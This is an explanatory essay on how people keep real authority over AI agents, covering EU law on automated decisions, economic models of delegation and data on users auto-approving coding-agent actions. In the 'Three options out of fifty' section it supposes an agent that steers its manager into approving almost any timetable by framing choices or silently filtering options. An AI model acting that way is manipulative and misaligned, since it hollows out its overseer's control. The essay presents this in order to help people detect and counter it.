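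Article 22 still applied in December 2026, though the EU was revising the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed changes to the article in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop these changes. The member states agreed on their full negotiating position in October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

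Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to make each decision themselves.

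This oversight duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Council of the EU gave final approval to changes in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *EU AI Act implementation*, by the European research project ALFIE, notes that the changes delay some requirements. The new dates are December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, the duty was therefore law but did not yet apply.

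European data protection authorities say a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer, even though the bank has the right to decide.

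### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew the same distinction in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A busy manager may have the right to reject any proposal, but if a subordinate knows much more than she does, she will often do best to approve the subordinate's proposal.

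In a simplified version of their model, the manager studies a question well enough to find the option she likes best with probability *E*, and that option is worth 100 to her. Otherwise, she relies on her subordinate, who finds a good proposal with probability *e*. The two have slightly different interests, so the subordinate's proposals are worth 80 to her on average. If neither finds anything, she keeps the old system and gains nothing.

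expected value = *E* × 100 + (1 − *E*) × *e* × 80

Suppose *e* is 0.9. If the manager studies one question in ten, she gets 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 80 = 74.8 on average, and her subordinate has real authority in 81% of cases. If she studies half the questions, she gets 50 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 80 = 86, and the subordinate's share falls to 45%. She has all the formal authority in both cases. If the extra study takes time worth more than 11.2 to her, approving without much thought is sensible.

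She has another reason to hold back with a human subordinate, because people who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good proposals. If her frequent interference lowered *e* to 0.6, she would get only 50 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 80 = 74, slightly less than if she had mostly left the subordinate alone.

AI removes this second reason. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) points out that a machine makes its predictions whether or not anyone overrules it. The manager can reject an agent's plan every day without discouraging it. If she still approves nearly everything, it is more likely because her time is limited or because the plans are good.

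An employer may leave a decision to a worker to keep the worker motivated, even when an AI's choices would suit the employer better. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study an employer who can give a decision to either a worker or an AI. The worker will investigate the options only if that effort is likely to affect the outcome. The paper shows that an employer who needs this effort is more likely to give the worker authority, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

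For example, suppose a receptionist who investigates each request sorts 90% of them correctly, while an AI on its own sorts 80% correctly. She has good reason to investigate. If the AI improves to 88%, she may start accepting its suggestions without investigating, which would lower the clinic's accuracy from 90% to 88%. Once the AI is better than 90%, the clinic no longer needs her effort for accuracy and would need another reason to keep her in charge, such as accountability.

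### Three options out of fifty

A person can also lose control while making a careful choice. Suppose the manager asks for a new Monday timetable. The agent drafts fifty and shows her three. She studies them and picks her favourite, but whether she has really made the decision depends on how the agent chose those three.

If it used her own criteria, she gets the timetable she would have picked from all fifty. If its criteria had nothing to do with hers, the three are a random selection from her point of view. For a random selection of *k* options from fifty, the best one has this average place in her own ranking:

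average place = (50 + 1) / (*k* + 1)

| What the manager sees | Average place of the result in her ranking |
|---|---|
| One timetable, chosen by unrelated criteria | 25.5 |
| Three timetables, chosen by unrelated criteria | 12.75 |
| The same three, plus two at random from the rejected ones | 8.5 |
| Three timetables, chosen by her own criteria | 1 |

Choosing from three options is much better for her than having no choice. But if the agent shows its own top three, the result always ranks near the top of the agent's ranking and, on average, only about 13th in hers, so the agent's filter influences the outcome more than her choice does.

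An agent that knew her preferences could get her to approve almost any timetable by showing it beside two that she likes less. This works for all but her bottom two, so the agent could get any of 48 out of the fifty approved, and she would have chosen it freely. The agent could also influence her choice without intending to. If it assumes that she won't pay for evening staff and drops every timetable with evening appointments, she may never learn that she could have had them.

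She can regain some control by asking which criteria the agent used and what it left out, and by having it add one randomly chosen rejected timetable to the three it offers. If its criteria are unrelated to hers, she will prefer the random timetable to the other three one time in four, which gives her about a 76% chance of noticing the mismatch within five such decisions. If the agent understands her well, she will almost never prefer the random timetable and can stop asking for it. But this doesn't help with timetables the agent never thought of.

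### Decisions that a busy person gives away

Agrawal and colleagues show that it can be rational to leave a decision to AI even when a person's input would improve it, because attention is limited. In their model, the more kinds of decision a person monitors, the worse they judge each one, so they do best to concentrate on the kinds where their judgment is worth most and leave the rest to the machine's prediction.

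Suppose the manager could review four kinds of decision that her agent makes. If she caught every problem, her reviews would be worth 100 a month for sorting urgent requests, 60 for double-booking, 30 for messages to patients and 10 for the layout of reports. The more kinds she reviews, the smaller the share of problems she catches:

| Kinds of decision she reviews | Share of problems she catches | Value of her reviews |
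|---|---|---|
| Urgent requests | 90% | 90 |
| Urgent requests and double-booking | 80% | 128 |
| The above and messages | 65% | 123.5 |
| All four | 50% | 100 |

She should review the first two and leave the messages to the agent. Reviewing the messages too would prevent problems worth 19.5, but she would be more stretched and would miss problems worth 24 elsewhere. Patients will therefore receive some messages that she would have corrected. She keeps the right to correct them, but the agent has real authority over their content.

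She may do best to hand over even more decisions when her job becomes more demanding. If urgent requests became five times as common, reviewing them alone would be worth 450, and reviewing double-booking too would reduce the total to 448. Agrawal and colleagues find more generally that when cases calling for human judgment become more frequent, people do best to monitor fewer kinds of decision and leave more of them to machines.

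In their model, a cautious organisation without good predictions usually plays safe, and only noticing a hidden benefit would change its decision. Good predictions lead it to take more risks, and then only noticing a hidden cost would change its decision. This suggests that as AI improves, a person who approves proposals should look more for hidden costs and less for hidden benefits. If the agent proposes moving diabetes check-ups online, for example, the manager may remember that many of these patients share a phone with a relative and won't discuss their health on it.

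### How often users approve automatically

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. This suggests that many of them had switched from approving each action to watching and intervening, which may be a better use of their attention. But people who dislike delegating may have stopped using the tool before they reached 750 sessions, so experience didn't necessarily cause the difference.

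When Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative to reviewing each permission request in 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of requests. That rate alone can't show whether users were rubber-stamping, because careful and careless reviewers can both approve 93%. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse all five, plus two harmless ones by mistake. A bored reviewer might refuse seven at random, and would then stop at least one harmful request only about a third of the time.

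An organisation could tell careful reviewers from bored ones by planting mistakes in the proposals they review. Suppose the clinic's owners slip ten faulty proposals into a month's work, such as a rule that double-books patients who need an interpreter, and make sure none takes effect even if the manager approves it. If she stops nine, she has real authority over much of what the agent does. If she stops one, the agent is making most of these decisions, and the owners need to give her fewer proposals or more time to read them.
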